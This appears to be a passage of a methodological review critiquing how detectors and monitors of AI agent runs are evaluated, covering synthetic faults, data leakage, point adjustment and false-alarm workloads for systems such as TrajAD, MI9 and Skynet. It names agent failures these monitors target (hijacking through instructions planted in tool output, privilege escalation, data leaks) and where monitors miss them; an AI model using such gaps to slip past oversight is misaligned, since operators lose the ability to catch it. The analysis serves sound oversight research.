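Advani warns that relying on faults written by GPT-5 "risks circularity". The same procedure produced the faults used to set the threshold and those used in the test, so the test doesn't measure how well the detector would do on faults that arise in other ways. The problem is milder here because the detector's networks learned only from good runs.

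### Recall without normal runs

To address this, Advani tested the detector on two outside collections. RAS-Eval, a security benchmark that supports both simulated and real tools, supplied 3,802 anomalous runs. Who&When supplied 184 logs of failures in multi-agent systems, with annotations that link each failure to a step. Recall was 0.86 on RAS-Eval and 0.92 on Who&When.

Neither test set contains a normal run, so precision and the false positive rate can't be calculated. A detector that flagged everything would have a recall of 1.00 on both. Two of the language-model judges in the comparison had a recall of 1.00 on Who&When. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, had a precision of only 0.77 on the synthetic runs, which means it flagged about 235 of the 1,000 normal ones. Its perfect recall may be due in large part to how readily it flags runs.

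The detector could have a similar problem. It learned what is normal from Galileo and AgentAlign, and runs from elsewhere have different tools and formats, so it might flag many of them even when nothing is wrong. Testing it on a few hundred successful runs from the same outside systems would show how often this happens. A recall of 0.86 would be impressive if the detector flagged 5% of those runs, but almost worthless if it flagged 80%.

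Advani was right not to combine all the test runs into one score. Of the 5,822 runs, 83% are anomalous, so a detector that flagged every run would have an F1 of 0.91.

### One changed step and a new ending

Liu and colleagues built a much larger dataset, TrajBench, for *TrajAD*. They started with 37,625 successful runs from AgentBank, a public collection that covers reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and tasks in simulated physical environments. They then used a language model to check the reasoning in each run and kept 34,436.

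They then changed one step in each run, usually in the middle. Depending on the type of fault, they replaced a sound thought with a mistaken one, gave a tool the wrong parameters, inserted a useless loop, removed a tool that the task needed, or declared the task finished but had the agent continue. A language model wrote the rest of the run to follow from the change. For example, if an agent has to wash a mug and put it on a shelf, the changed step might have the agent decide that the mug is already clean. In the new ending, the agent would put the dirty mug on the shelf.

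This is more realistic than inserting steps and leaving the rest alone, because real errors have consequences. But the model also seems to have written the tools' replies after the change. If so, those replies are guesses about what the environment would have returned.

The procedure produced 31,742 usable faulty runs. Liu and colleagues paired each with its original, which gave 63,484 runs, half of them anomalous. The labels came from the program, which recorded the step it had changed.

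People reviewed a sample of 500 runs and agreed with the labelled fault type in 96.2% of cases and the labelled position in 94.5%. This is good evidence that the faults are in the labelled positions, although the reviewers apparently checked existing labels, which tends to produce more agreement than labelling from scratch. The 94.5% figure can't come from one verdict per run, since 94.5% of 500 is 472.5, but it may be an average over several reviewers. The review did not cover whether real agents make these mistakes, or make them in these proportions. Each of the three types makes up about a third of the faults because Liu and colleagues designed the dataset that way.

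The researchers set aside 10% of the runs from each task, about 6,350 in total, for testing and trained the detector on the rest. This test is more circular than Advani's because the same procedure made the faults in both the training and test data. The paper doesn't specify whether an altered run and its original were always kept on the same side of the split. If the split was random, about nine in ten test runs had their original or altered counterpart in the training data.

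TrajAD's headline score is a macro-F1 of 81.81%, the average of its F1 scores for finding anomalies and for recognising normal runs. This score isn't comparable with Advani's 0.92, which covers only anomalies. On balanced data, a detector that flags every run has an F1 of 0.67 for anomalies but a macro-F1 of only 0.33.

The headline figure is also hard to reconcile with the other scores. Liu and colleagues report a precision of 82.90% and a recall of 82.49%. If both refer to anomalies and half of the test runs are anomalous, macro-F1 should be 82.7%. That is close to the headline figure, but for Phi-3-mini, one of the models in the comparison, the same calculation gives 54% against a reported 31%. Perhaps the precision and recall are averages over both classes, or answers in the wrong format were counted as errors. Readers cannot reconstruct the confusion matrix from these numbers, so TrajAD's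 false positive rate is unknown.

The detector located the fault in 53.75% of cases, compared with 9.07% for the best untrained model. Liu and colleagues required both the exact step and a matching description because models often guessed the step.

Training on 50,000 runs instead of the full set raised macro-F1 to 85.31% and the localisation score to 61.02%. Liu and colleagues still kept the lower figures as their main result, which is better practice than reporting the version that scored best on the test. If the amount of training data alone can move the score by 3.5 points, a lead of two or three points is little evidence that one detector is better than another.

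They also trained a version of the detector without the tasks set in simulated physical surroundings, then tested it on those tasks. Its macro-F1 was 83.09%, almost the same as the 83.84% for a detector trained with them, but localisation fell from 52.54% to 38.25%. Detection therefore carried over to an unfamiliar kind of task, but the same procedure made the faults in every area, so the experiment can't show whether detection would carry over to natural faults.

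### Scenarios, logs and verdicts from language models

Language models produced nearly everything in the evaluation of MI9, the framework that turns policies into finite-state machines. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,033 scenarios, 671 with an attack and 362 benign, set in industries such as pharmaceuticals and finance. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote what the paper calls governance logs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a different prompt, then read each scenario and its logs and used a rubric that defined the violations to determine how many each framework had detected.

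Wang and colleagues compared MI9 with two combinations of existing products. Both used Open Policy Agent, which checks actions against written policies. One took its logs from OpenTelemetry and the other from LangSmith, a commercial service for tracing agents.

| Framework | Detection rate | "False positive rate" as printed | Share of attempted violations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI9 | 99.81% | 0.0121 | 58% |
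| OpenTelemetry and Open Policy Agent | 93.98% | 0.0242 | 12% |
| LangSmith and Open Policy Agent | 68.52% | 0.0000 | 2% |

It is unclear whether MI9 itself ever ran. Wang and colleagues say its detection logic consists of fixed rules and needs no language model, but they also describe the governance logs as the output of Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the model wrote the logs that record each framework's detections, the test measured Gemini's predictions of how well the three frameworks would perform. Wang and colleagues sensibly used separate prompts to keep the answers from leaking to the judge, but models from the same family can still share assumptions about what a violation looks like.

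The design of the comparison also favours MI9. The traces use MI9's own event format, which includes events such as goal changes and memory reads. Wang and colleagues believe that most violations begin with such events. LangSmith did not receive them. OpenTelemetry received the same stream as MI9 but worked only at the level of web requests, database operations and tool calls. Part of MI9's lead therefore reflects which events each framework could use. This is a fair argument for monitoring events like goal changes and memory reads, but it is weak evidence of the quality of MI9's rules.

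Wang and colleagues calculate the false positive rate by dividing false alarms by all the detections a framework claimed, whereas the usual rate divides them by the number of normal runs. Their figure is therefore one minus precision. The paper's table labels the rate as a percentage, but it isn't clear whether MI9's 0.0121 means 0.0121% or 1.21%. If it means 1.21%, and MI9 made one correct detection in each of the 671 attack scenarios, there were about eight false alarms, equivalent to 2.2% of the 362 benign scenarios. A framework can also lower this rate by making more correct detections, without any change in how it treats normal runs.

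Wang and colleagues suggest that LangSmith had no false alarms because it detected so few violations. This explanation is unconvincing, since LangSmith still detected more than two thirds of the violations.

The detection rate is an average over scenarios, and the paper doesn't explain how it counts benign ones. A benign scenario has no violations to detect, so its rate is zero divided by zero. If the calculation counted each benign scenario as 100%, a monitor that never raised an alert would have scored 35%.

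An average can also hide how few scenarios tested the risks that matter most to a particular buyer. Privilege escalation, in which an agent gains permissions it should not have, is one of the main risks MI9 is meant to address, but only nine scenarios involved it, compared with 148 on model inversion (reconstructing private training data from a model's answers). Even if MI9 caught all nine, its true detection rate could be well below 100%, because a monitor with a true rate of 72% would catch all nine about one time in twenty.

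The last column of the table is probably more useful to an operator than the first. MI9 reportedly detected nearly every violation but blocked only 58% of the attempts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the framework still needs validation in live use and warn against adopting the dataset as a benchmark.

### A monitor with no reported score

In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) give no accuracy figure for RiskGate, a monitor that looks for gradual changes in an agent's behaviour, unequal treatment of customer groups and suspicious sequences of actions. They state that they have not measured its detection rates or false positive rates on either live or synthetic data.

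They offer worked examples instead. In one, an attacker sends five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each just under the $5,000 limit above which a second person must approve. RiskGate has a rule for three or more such transfers that together exceed the limit, and it blocks the fifth. The example shows that the rule can respond to the case it was written for, but not how many customers who pay a supplier in instalments would also trigger it. As stated, the rule should already have applied to the third transfer, and a test on real software would show when the block actually happens.

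Marín and Chaudhary also rate RiskGate's coverage of eleven agent failures from an earlier study as high for two, partial for eight and low for one. These ratings are judgments about the design and were not tested. The paper includes one impressive percentage, an 81.5% reduction in behavioural drift, but they make clear that it comes from another researcher's simulations of different methods. A buyer should treat RiskGate as untested, though that is still a clearer position than having a detection rate of 99.81% without knowing what produced it.

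### Facts to find before interpreting a figure

A reader needs seven facts to interpret a detection score:

- **Source of the normal runs.** If they come from a different place than the faulty ones, a detector may score well by recognising the source.
- **Source of the faults.** It matters whether the same procedure also made the faults used for training or for setting the threshold.
- **Class ratio.** Precision and F1 change with the share of faulty runs, and a test without normal runs can measure only recall.
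- **Labeller.** A program, a language model or a person may have decided what was faulty and what counted as detected. If people checked the labels, the reader should find out how many they checked and whether they could see the original answer.
- **Threshold rule.** A threshold that is best for balanced data may raise far too many alerts in live use, and one chosen on the test data makes the score too high.
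- **Unit.** The score may count steps, runs, violations or scenarios, and an average over scenarios can differ from a total over violations.
- **Counts.** With the numbers of true and false positives and negatives, a reader can recalculate every measure under the usual definitions and see how much of a difference could be due to chance.

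## Checking whether a synthetic score reflects real detection skill

A detector can score well on synthetic faults without recognising any of them if some other difference in the data separates the faulty runs from the normal ones. The way the developers made the data suggests what that difference might be, and a simple experiment can often show whether the detector relied on it.

### Traces of the generator

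A program or language model that generates synthetic faults leaves its own marks, such as extra steps, a usual position for the fault or a change in writing style. A detector that relies on these marks will find faults from the same generator but may miss all others.

Yibing Liu and colleagues ran into this problem with TrajBench, the dataset of altered runs behind *TrajAD*. In preliminary tests, models named the correct step about 71.5% of the time, but their outputs showed that they had often guessed the step without identifying what was wrong with it. The paper doesn't name these models or explain why guessing worked so well. One likely reason is that the researchers mostly altered steps in the middle of a run. If every run had five steps and the fault were at step 3 in 60% of them, a program that always answered "3" would be right 60% of the time without reading the runs.

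This is why they also required a matching description of the error, but the threshold for a match is low, at a similarity of 0.2. The similarity is 2M/T, where M is the number of characters in matching blocks and T is the total number of characters in both texts. For example, "the mug is dirty" and "the tool is wrong" have 9 matching characters and 33 characters in total, so their similarity is 18/33, or 0.55, and they count as a match. Untrained models still scored poorly under this rule, so guessing alone wasn't enough for a high score, but TrajAD's own localisation score may include some lucky guesses. It would be easier to interpret next to the score of a program that always picks the most common position.

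A detector can also score well by picking up on the length of a run. For *Trajectory Guard*, GPT-5 inserted one to three steps into good runs, and in both of the example pairs that Advani prints, the faulty copy is two steps longer. Suppose good runs have three to eight steps, with each length equally common, and GPT-5 adds one, two or three steps with equal probability. The number of steps alone would then separate faulty from good runs with an AUC of 0.77. The networks in Advani's detector were trained without faulty runs, but length could still have helped the detector. It reconstructs long runs poorly even when they are valid, so an inserted step might raise the anomaly score whatever the step contains.

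A reader who has the data can test for such cues by training a small classifier on only superficial features (step count, character count and punctuation). If its AUC is near 0.5, those features don't explain the detector's score. If its AUC is 0.77 and the detector's is 0.80, the detector may have learned little else. A high score for the small classifier doesn't prove that the detector uses the same cue, so the next step is to retest the detector on normal and faulty runs of equal length.

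Testers need a different control for style, because in TrajBench a language model wrote everything after the altered step, while the normal runs kept their original endings. The writer therefore changes at exactly the point the detector has to find. To check for this effect, a tester can make sham copies by having the same model rewrite the second half of a good run without introducing a fault. Suppose a detector flags 82% of faulty copies and 18% of originals. If it flags 20% of the sham copies, the rewriting made almost no difference, but if it flags 70%, it mostly recognises rewritten text. Liu and colleagues report no such comparison.

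*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this problem by using the same generator for both classes, with 503 safe and 497 unsafe runs. The generator produced safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario. In the safe version, the risk is absent, or the agent resists it or handles it correctly. A detector can't separate these classes by recognising the generator's general style, though the generator might still write safe and unsafe endings differently.

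They also tested whether training on their synthetic runs helps with other data. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 2,000 additional runs and tested it on R-Judge, 564 cases that they describe as records of real agent interactions. Accuracy rose from 81.0% to 87.6%, or about 37 more correct verdicts. This is decent evidence that the model learned more than the generator's habits, but it isn't conclusive, because fine-tuning also teaches a model the task and the answer format, which could raise its accuracy on any similar benchmark. Fine-tuning a second model on 2,000 runs from a different generator would help separate the two explanations.

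### Originals and copies on both sides of the split

Liu and colleagues don't say whether they kept each altered run in TrajBench on the same side of the train-test split as its original. If they didn't, the detector could have used what it learned from one run in training to classify the other in testing.

Suppose the training data include a normal eight-step run and the test data include a copy altered at step 5, with the first four steps unchanged. A model that has memorized the original can locate the fault by finding where the copy first differs from it. This wouldn't work on a new run in live use, because the model would have no original to compare it with. The reverse arrangement might lower the score. If the altered copy is in the training data and the original is in the test data, a model that has memorized the first four steps as the start of a faulty run may wrongly flag the original.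 The design alone therefore doesn't show whether the overlap raises or lowers the score, or by how much.

One detector was trained without tasks in simulated physical surroundings and then tested on them, so no pair could be divided between the training and test data. Detection hardly changed, so leakage probably did little to raise the headline detection score, though this evidence is indirect. The 14-point drop in localisation could be due to either the loss of memorised originals or the unfamiliar tasks.

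Someone with the data and the trained model could check this without retraining by separately scoring the test runs whose counterpart is in the training set and those whose counterpart is also in the test set. A random split with 10% for testing would put about 635 of the 6,350 test runs in the second group. For that group, with a score near 82%, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so a gap of five points would be hard to attribute to chance. For a new dataset, it is simpler to keep each original and all its copies on the same side of the split, preferably with all other runs of the same task. Advani set aside all test runs, good and faulty, before any training.

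Such mistakes are common in neighbouring fields. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp et al., 2022) examined 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten known pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. The most common included unrepresentative data and the use of information that would not be available in practice.

### Normal and faulty runs from different sources

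Arp and colleagues also describe a case where the two classes came from different places. In one collection of Android apps, the harmless ones came mainly from Google's own app store, and the store's web address was one of the five features that best identified an app as harmless. The classifier had partly learned where an app came from rather than what it did.

Skynet, the detector that turns workflows into graphs, has the same potential problem. Zhang and colleagues took all of its normal runs from ETO, a collection of agent runs in three simulated environments: household chores (AlfWorld), science experiments (SciWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). The 808 anomalies came from three other benchmarks, with 497 from ATBench, 200 from AgentErrorBench (failures that involve no attacker) and 111 from Agent-SafetyBench (safety tests). Any feature that distinguishes ETO from these benchmarks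 therefore also distinguishes normal from faulty runs in the test. A detector trained only on ETO might flag any run from elsewhere, including good ones.

Zhang and colleagues offer two safeguards. One is that different groups released the three anomaly benchmarks independently, so nobody could design the faults to suit the detector. This independence doesn't help with the source problem, and probably makes it worse, because each group has its own tools, tasks and ways of recording a run.

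They also removed shortcuts from the data by deleting the raw text and normalising the size of each graph, but they describe this only for the graph detectors that they compared with Skynet. Even for those detectors, they kept the name of the tool at each step. ATBench draws on a pool of 2,084 tools, so the tool names alone would probably distinguish many of its runs from those of an agent tidying a simulated kitchen.

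Skynet caught every run in AgentErrorBench, across 17 categories that include subtle faults such as blaming the wrong cause. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that it detects many kinds of failure, but a detector that flagged every AgentErrorBench run as unfamiliar would score the same. On ATBench, its recall ranged from 74% for instructions hidden in content that the agent reads to 100% for malicious tools. Recall should not vary so much if Skynet reacted only to a run's source, unless the categories also differ in tools or graph shape. Skynet therefore probably detects something about the faults themselves, but the published test can't show how much.

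The evaluation lacks a control set of normal runs from the anomaly benchmarks, but ATBench has one. Zhang and colleagues used its 497 unsafe runs, of which Skynet flagged 411, and left out its 503 safe runs. Here is how three possible results on the safe runs would change the interpretation of that detection rate.

| Safe ATBench runs flagged | False alarms | Precision on ATBench | What it would suggest |
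|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 99% | Skynet separates faulty from safe runs |
| 40% | 201 | 67% | Some skill, with a large effect of the source |
| 83% | 417 | 50% | Skynet can't tell the two apart |

The true figure is probably well above 1%, judging by language models' results on the full benchmark. Li and colleagues report a precision of 68.5% and a recall of 87.1% for GPT-5.4, which had the highest F1. That works out to about 199 false alarms, or 40% of the safe runs. Its F1 of 76.7% is only ten points above the 66.4% that a detector would score by flagging every run. Gemini-3-Flash flagged about 18% of the safe runs and caught 71% of the unsafe ones.

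Zhang and colleagues report that Skynet reaches an F1 of 90% on what they also call ATBench, with fewer than 1% of normal runs flagged. The normal runs in that test were chores, experiments and shopping tasks from ETO, so this F1 measures something different from the F1 of models that read the whole run. If the two were comparable, Skynet's lead would be remarkable for a small graph model that sees attributes such as roles and tool names.

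A good detector may flag some of the 503 safe runs. Some contain an attack that the agent resisted, and an operator may well want to know about those. A tester should therefore report these runs separately from the safe runs in which nothing was wrong.

Where no matched normal runs exist, a tester can hold out part of the normal data, for example by training Skynet on the household and science runs and testing it on the shopping runs. If it flagged half of the shopping runs, it would be reacting to unfamiliar tasks, and its perfect recall on other people's benchmarks would be weak evidence of detection skill. More matched data are also becoming available. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) extends ATBench's method of pairing safe and unsafe runs to two more agent settings.

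### Narrow coverage

A detector may catch a few kinds of fault well and others hardly at all, and a test that covers only the first group won't show this. Zhang and colleagues tested six other detectors alongside Skynet. The table shows the recall of four of the seven, along with their false positive rates on 562 normal runs from ETO.

| Detector | Agent-SafetyBench (111 runs) | AgentErrorBench (200 runs) | ATBench (497 runs) | False positive rate |
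|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet | 100% | 100% | 82.70% | 0.89% |
| F-GAE | 99.10% | 98.50% | 84.31% | 2.14% |
| Guardian | 100% | 100% | 18.31% | 0.18% |
| CoLA | 100% | 7.00% | 50.30% | 5.87% |

Guardian, which models how agents interact over time, would have looked nearly perfect and better than Skynet if the test had stopped after the first two benchmarks, where it raised one false alarm to Skynet's five. But it missed 406 of 497 unsafe runs on ATBench. CoLA, a general-purpose graph detector, caught every anomaly in one benchmark but only 14 of 200 in another.

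A combined score depends on how many runs each benchmark contributes, so it doesn't solve the problem. Guardian's recall on all 808 anomalies is 49.75%, mainly because ATBench supplies 62% of them. If each benchmark counted equally, the average would be 73%. The AgentErrorBench column is the relevant one for an operator who mostly expects faults like those in that benchmark, provided the result isn't due to where the runs came from.

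The combined results also contain an error that affects the ranking. The paper reports 86.92% recall for F-GAE, a general-purpose autoencoder for graphs, but F-GAE caught about 110, 197 and 419 anomalies in the three benchmarks, or 726 out of 808, which is 89.9%. The corrected recall is slightly higher than Skynet's 89.4%, though F-GAE also raised more than twice as many false alarms. F-GAE has no special knowledge of agents, so its high recall is a further sign that many of these anomalies differ from the normal runs in rather coarse ways.

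Breaking recall down by type of fault helps only if each type has enough examples. Skynet's 100% recall on causal misattribution is based on only five runs.

Evaluators can test coverage more rigorously by freezing the detector and then asking someone else to produce faults by a different method. They can also examine individual alerts to see what triggered them. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) recommended this for network intrusion detection, arguing that understanding what a detector can find, and why, matters more than its overall score.

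### Point adjustment

A scoring rule can make a poor detector look excellent even when the data are sound. The best-known case is point adjustment, a rule for continuous records such as sensor readings. If the detector flags any time step within an anomaly, the evaluator counts every step of that anomaly as detected before calculating precision and recall.

Suppose a record has 100 time steps, with an anomaly from step 41 to step 60. A detector flags five steps at random: 12, 30, 47, 71 and 88. Only step 47 lies within the anomaly.

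| Scoring rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each time step as flagged | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Apply point adjustment first | 20/24 = 0.83 | 20/20 = 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Take precision before adjustment and recall after it | 1/5 = 0.20 | 20/20 = 1.00 | 0.33 |

One alert during an incident may be all an operator needs, which justifies giving full recall. But the rule also counts one lucky flag as 20 true positives while counting each false flag only once, so precision rises from 0.20 to 0.83. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) notes that calculating precision before the adjustment avoids this.

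Long anomalies make the effect stronger. A detector that flags 1% of time steps at random has a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of hitting a 500-step anomaly at least once. If such anomalies make up 12% of the record, then after adjustment recall is almost 1, precision is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.01 × 0.88) = 0.93, and F1 is 0.96.

Real results match this calculation. Kim and colleagues gave random scores to SWaT, a widely used dataset from a water-treatment test plant (*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, 2022). F1 was 0.969 with point adjustment and 0.216 without it. In some datasets, one correct flag is enough for a respectable score. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) describes a test set in which one anomaly, about 35,000 time steps long, accounts for around 65% of all anomalous steps. A single random flag anywhere in that anomaly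 would give an adjusted recall of about 0.65.

Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter version, PA%K, which adjusts an anomaly only if the detector flags at least K% of it. The random detector above flagged 5% of the anomaly, so with K = 20 its F1 would stay at 0.08. Another variant counts an anomaly as detected only if the first correct flag comes within a set number of steps, which is better suited to a vehicle that needs time to brake. With a limit of five steps, the flag at step 47 would be too late.

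Point adjustment is still in use. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) reports adjusted F1, but it also gives the unadjusted score and the area under the PA%K curve, so readers can compare them. When a paper gives only the adjusted score, a reader with the data can score a random detector with the same code. Kim and colleagues also recommend comparing a trained detector with an untrained network. If the random detector or the untrained network scores close to the published result, training may have improved detection very little.

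### The best of many attempts

Researchers have since introduced several measures to replace point adjustment. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested whether detectors with no skill could score well on these too. The main data were 250 time series with one anomaly each, typically covering 0.34% of the series. Lyu counted how often a random or otherwise uninformative detector reached 90% of the best score from six real detectors.

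| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 attempts | Best of 41 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, which gives credit for alerts near an anomaly | 11% of series | 60% | 98% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K with K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 2% | 5% | 8% |

None of the replacement measures was easy to fool with one attempt, but they become easier to fool when a developer runs a detector many times with different random settings and reports only the best run. If a random detector succeeds 4% of the time, the best of ten independent attempts would succeed 34% of the time (1 − 0.96¹⁰) if every series were equally easy, whereas Lyu measured 25%.

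The area under the ROC curve varies a lot in these tests because each series has only one anomaly. A random detector that happens to give high scores near that anomaly gets a high area, and with enough attempts this will eventually happen. The area under the precision–recall curve is harder to inflate because the precision of random alerts stays near the prevalence, which is 0.34% here. Lyu therefore recommends measures based on precision and recall, and asks developers to disclose how many attempts they made.

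The percentages depend on the six real detectors, which all use fairly simple methods. Random detectors would probably reach 90% of a stronger detector's score less often. Making many attempts also inflated a precision–recall measure on NAB, one of the five other benchmarks. The advice to disclose the number of attempts still seems sound for agent monitors. Skynet's recall differed by 5.4 points between two experiments with the same design and data, so a developer could gain several points by running it several times and publishing the best result, without improving the detector.

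Random attempts had a median affiliation F1 of 0.68. A published affiliation F1 of 0.70 would therefore be almost no evidence of detection skill, although it might be a respectable score for ordinary F1.

### Benchmarks with easy or wrong answers

In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020), Wu and Keogh found that popular datasets contained many wrong labels and many anomalies so obvious that decades-old methods could find them. An F1 of 1.0 on a mislabeled dataset suggests a mistake in the evaluation or even fraud, because the detector must have agreed with the wrong labels too.

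They also found that anomalies often came near the end of a record, because many machines run until they fail and the recording then stops. A rule that always flags the last time step is very likely to be right on such data. Agent logs could have the same bias if a run stops when the agent fails. A tester can check for this bias by scoring that rule on the logs, or by cutting every run off at a random point before testing.

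Later work suggests that evaluation has improved less than the number of new detectors implies. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (AISTATS 2026) concludes that it is still unclear which methods perform best, largely because evaluation is flawed. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) sorts metrics by what they are good for and counts resistance to random scoring among the desirable properties.

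### What a synthetic test can establish

Synthetic tests can still be useful because their labels can be very reliable. Li and colleagues report that when people checked all 1,000 runs in ATBench, they changed only 5 of the safe or unsafe verdicts. The finer labels were less certain. The reviewers corrected 165 of them, and in a separate study people agreed on how the agent had failed in only 67.3% of cases. A low score for naming the type of failure may therefore partly reflect unreliable labels.

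Synthetic tests are also repeatable. A team can run the same faults through every new version of its detector, or vary only one property of a fault. For example, a tester could make an agent send 1, 10 or 100 customer records to the wrong address and have the same model rewrite the run each time. A detector that responds to the size of the leak should score larger leaks higher. If a detector gives all three runs the same high score, it may be responding to the rewriting, although some detectors rightly treat any leak as serious.

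A synthetic test is most useful for showing that a detector fails. The flaws described here mostly make a test easier, so a detector that still misses a fault is unlikely to catch a subtler version in live use. For example, the four Git attacks that *AgentSpy* missed are reason enough to add a rule, regardless of how common such attacks are.

A detector that fails a synthetic test may still be useful. One of the steps counted as faulty in *Trajectory Guard* was a harmless look at a maintenance schedule, and an operator may prefer a detector that ignores it to one that raises an alert. A detector can also fail because the test doesn't suit it. Guardian was built for teams of agents that exchange messages, so its low recall on ATBench may partly reflect runs with few messages between agents. An operator with a team of agents should test Guardian on their own runs before rejecting it.

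## Turning a reported score into expected alerts and misses

Skynet's precision of 99.31% in its combined test means that 722 of its 727 alerts were correct. But the test had 808 anomalous runs and 562 normal ones, so the prevalence of anomalies was 59%. If nearly all runs were normal, Skynet would raise many more false alarms for each anomaly it caught. An operator can estimate how many from the detector's recall r, its false positive rate f and the prevalence p.

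### The precision formula

Of N runs, Np are anomalous. The detector flags rNp of these and misses (1 − r)Np. The other N(1 − p) runs are normal, and it flags fN(1 − p) of them. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' theorem to alerts to argue that false alarms are the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alert by the detector's accuracy without considering how rare intrusions are. In his example, a small computer network logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A detector that catches both and wrongly flags one normal event in 100,000 has a precision of about 66%. If its recall drops to 70%, precision is still 58%. But if it wrongly flags one normal event in 1,000, it raises about 100 false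 alarms a day, and precision is 2% even with perfect recall.

The share of unflagged runs that are normal is nearly always high, so it is of very little use to a buyer. If 0.1% of runs are anomalous, a detector that never raises an alert scores 99.9% on this measure.

### Two detectors on 100,000 runs

Zhang and colleagues report r = 89.36% and f = 0.89% for Skynet. For *Trajectory Guard*, f again has to be calculated from the counts, this time for both synthetic collections together. The detector had a recall of 0.91 and a precision of 0.94, so it caught about 761 of 836 faulty runs and raised about 810 alerts, about 49 of them false. The test had 1,000 normal runs, so f is about 5%.

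The table applies both sets of figures to 100,000 runs, with ten minutes to review each alert. Its results hold only if the detectors keep their test scores in live use, which is an optimistic assumption given how the developers built those tests.

| Detector | Prevalence | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet | 1% | 894 | 106 | 881 | 50% | 296 |
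| Skynet | 0.1% | 89 | 11 | 889 | 9% | 163 |
| Skynet | 0.01% | 9 | 1 | 890 | 1% | 150 |
| Trajectory Guard | 1% | 910 | 90 | 4,950 | 15.5% | 977 |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.1% | 91 | 9 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 848 |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.01% | 9 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.2% | 835 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes as anomalies become rarer, because almost all runs are normal in every row. Most of the review work therefore remains even when there are fewer anomalies to find. At a prevalence of 0.01%, reviewers would spend about 17 hours for each anomaly they found with Skynet, and about 92 with Trajectory Guard. The two detectors have similar published F1 scores (0.94 and 0.92, on different tests), but Trajectory Guard would raise more than five times as many false alarms.

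Abbasi and colleagues made the same conversion for detectors of agents hijacked by instructions that an attacker planted in a tool's output. In the evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples in test sets that also included normal ones, and no evaluation varied that share. They then tested a simple classifier, which had a respectable AUC of 0.879. At an attack rate of 2%, it would raise 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, and 7.6% of those alerts would be real attacks (its precision).

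They also found that f depends on which harmless sessions the detector sees. The classifier flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. Depending on the mix of the two, its precision at the same 2% attack rate ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. Trajectory Guard's implied false positive rate also varies, though less, from about 4% on AgentAlign to almost 10% on Galileo. 100,000 normal runs could therefore produce about 4,000 to 10,000 false alarms, depending on which collection they resemble.

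F1 scores from balanced tests don't carry over to live use either. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict from an agent's early steps that it will later act unethically, using pairs of ethical and unethical runs. One small model, Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct, had an F1 of 0.667 in all five subject areas. Flagging every run in a balanced test gives the same score, and the model almost certainly did that. If 1% of runs were unethical, flagging all of 100,000 runs would give an F1 of 0.02 and produce 100,000 alerts.

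### What five false alarms can establish

Skynet's false positive rate of 0.89% comes from five false alarms in 562 normal runs. Another sample of 562 runs might easily have produced two or nine. The exact 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from roughly 0.3% to 2.1%, and the uncertainty carries through to the workload on 100,000 runs:

| Prevalence | Total alerts | Precision | Reviewer hours |
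|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,180 to 2,940 | 76% to 30% | 197 to 489 |
| 0.1% | 380 to 2,150 | 24% to 4% | 63 to 359 |
| 0.01% | 300 to 2,070 | 3% to 0.4% | 50 to 345 |

At a prevalence of 0.1%, the published test results are consistent with a workload of anywhere from less than two weeks to about nine weeks for one reviewer. The uncertainty in recall (r) matters much less. The detector caught 722 of 808 anomalies, which gives an interval for r of about 87% to 91%, or about two more or two fewer caught per hundred anomalies.

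The interval accounts only for chance variation in which normal runs ended up in the test. Differences between the test's household, science and shopping tasks and an operator's own traffic could move f well outside that range.

A test without any false alarms still leaves the false alarm rate uncertain. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tried flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, but its true false alarm rate could be as high as 0.4%. At a 2% attack rate, its precision could therefore be anywhere from 77% to 100%. To show with 95% confidence that a false alarm rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 normal runs without a false alarm.

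### One check per run or one per step

The calculations so far assume one decision per run. If a monitor checks every step and the checks are independent, a false positive rate of 1% per step becomes 39.5% per 50-step run. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the monitor would falsely flag about 39,500 of 100,000 runs. An operator who mistook the 1% for a rate per run would expect about 1,000.

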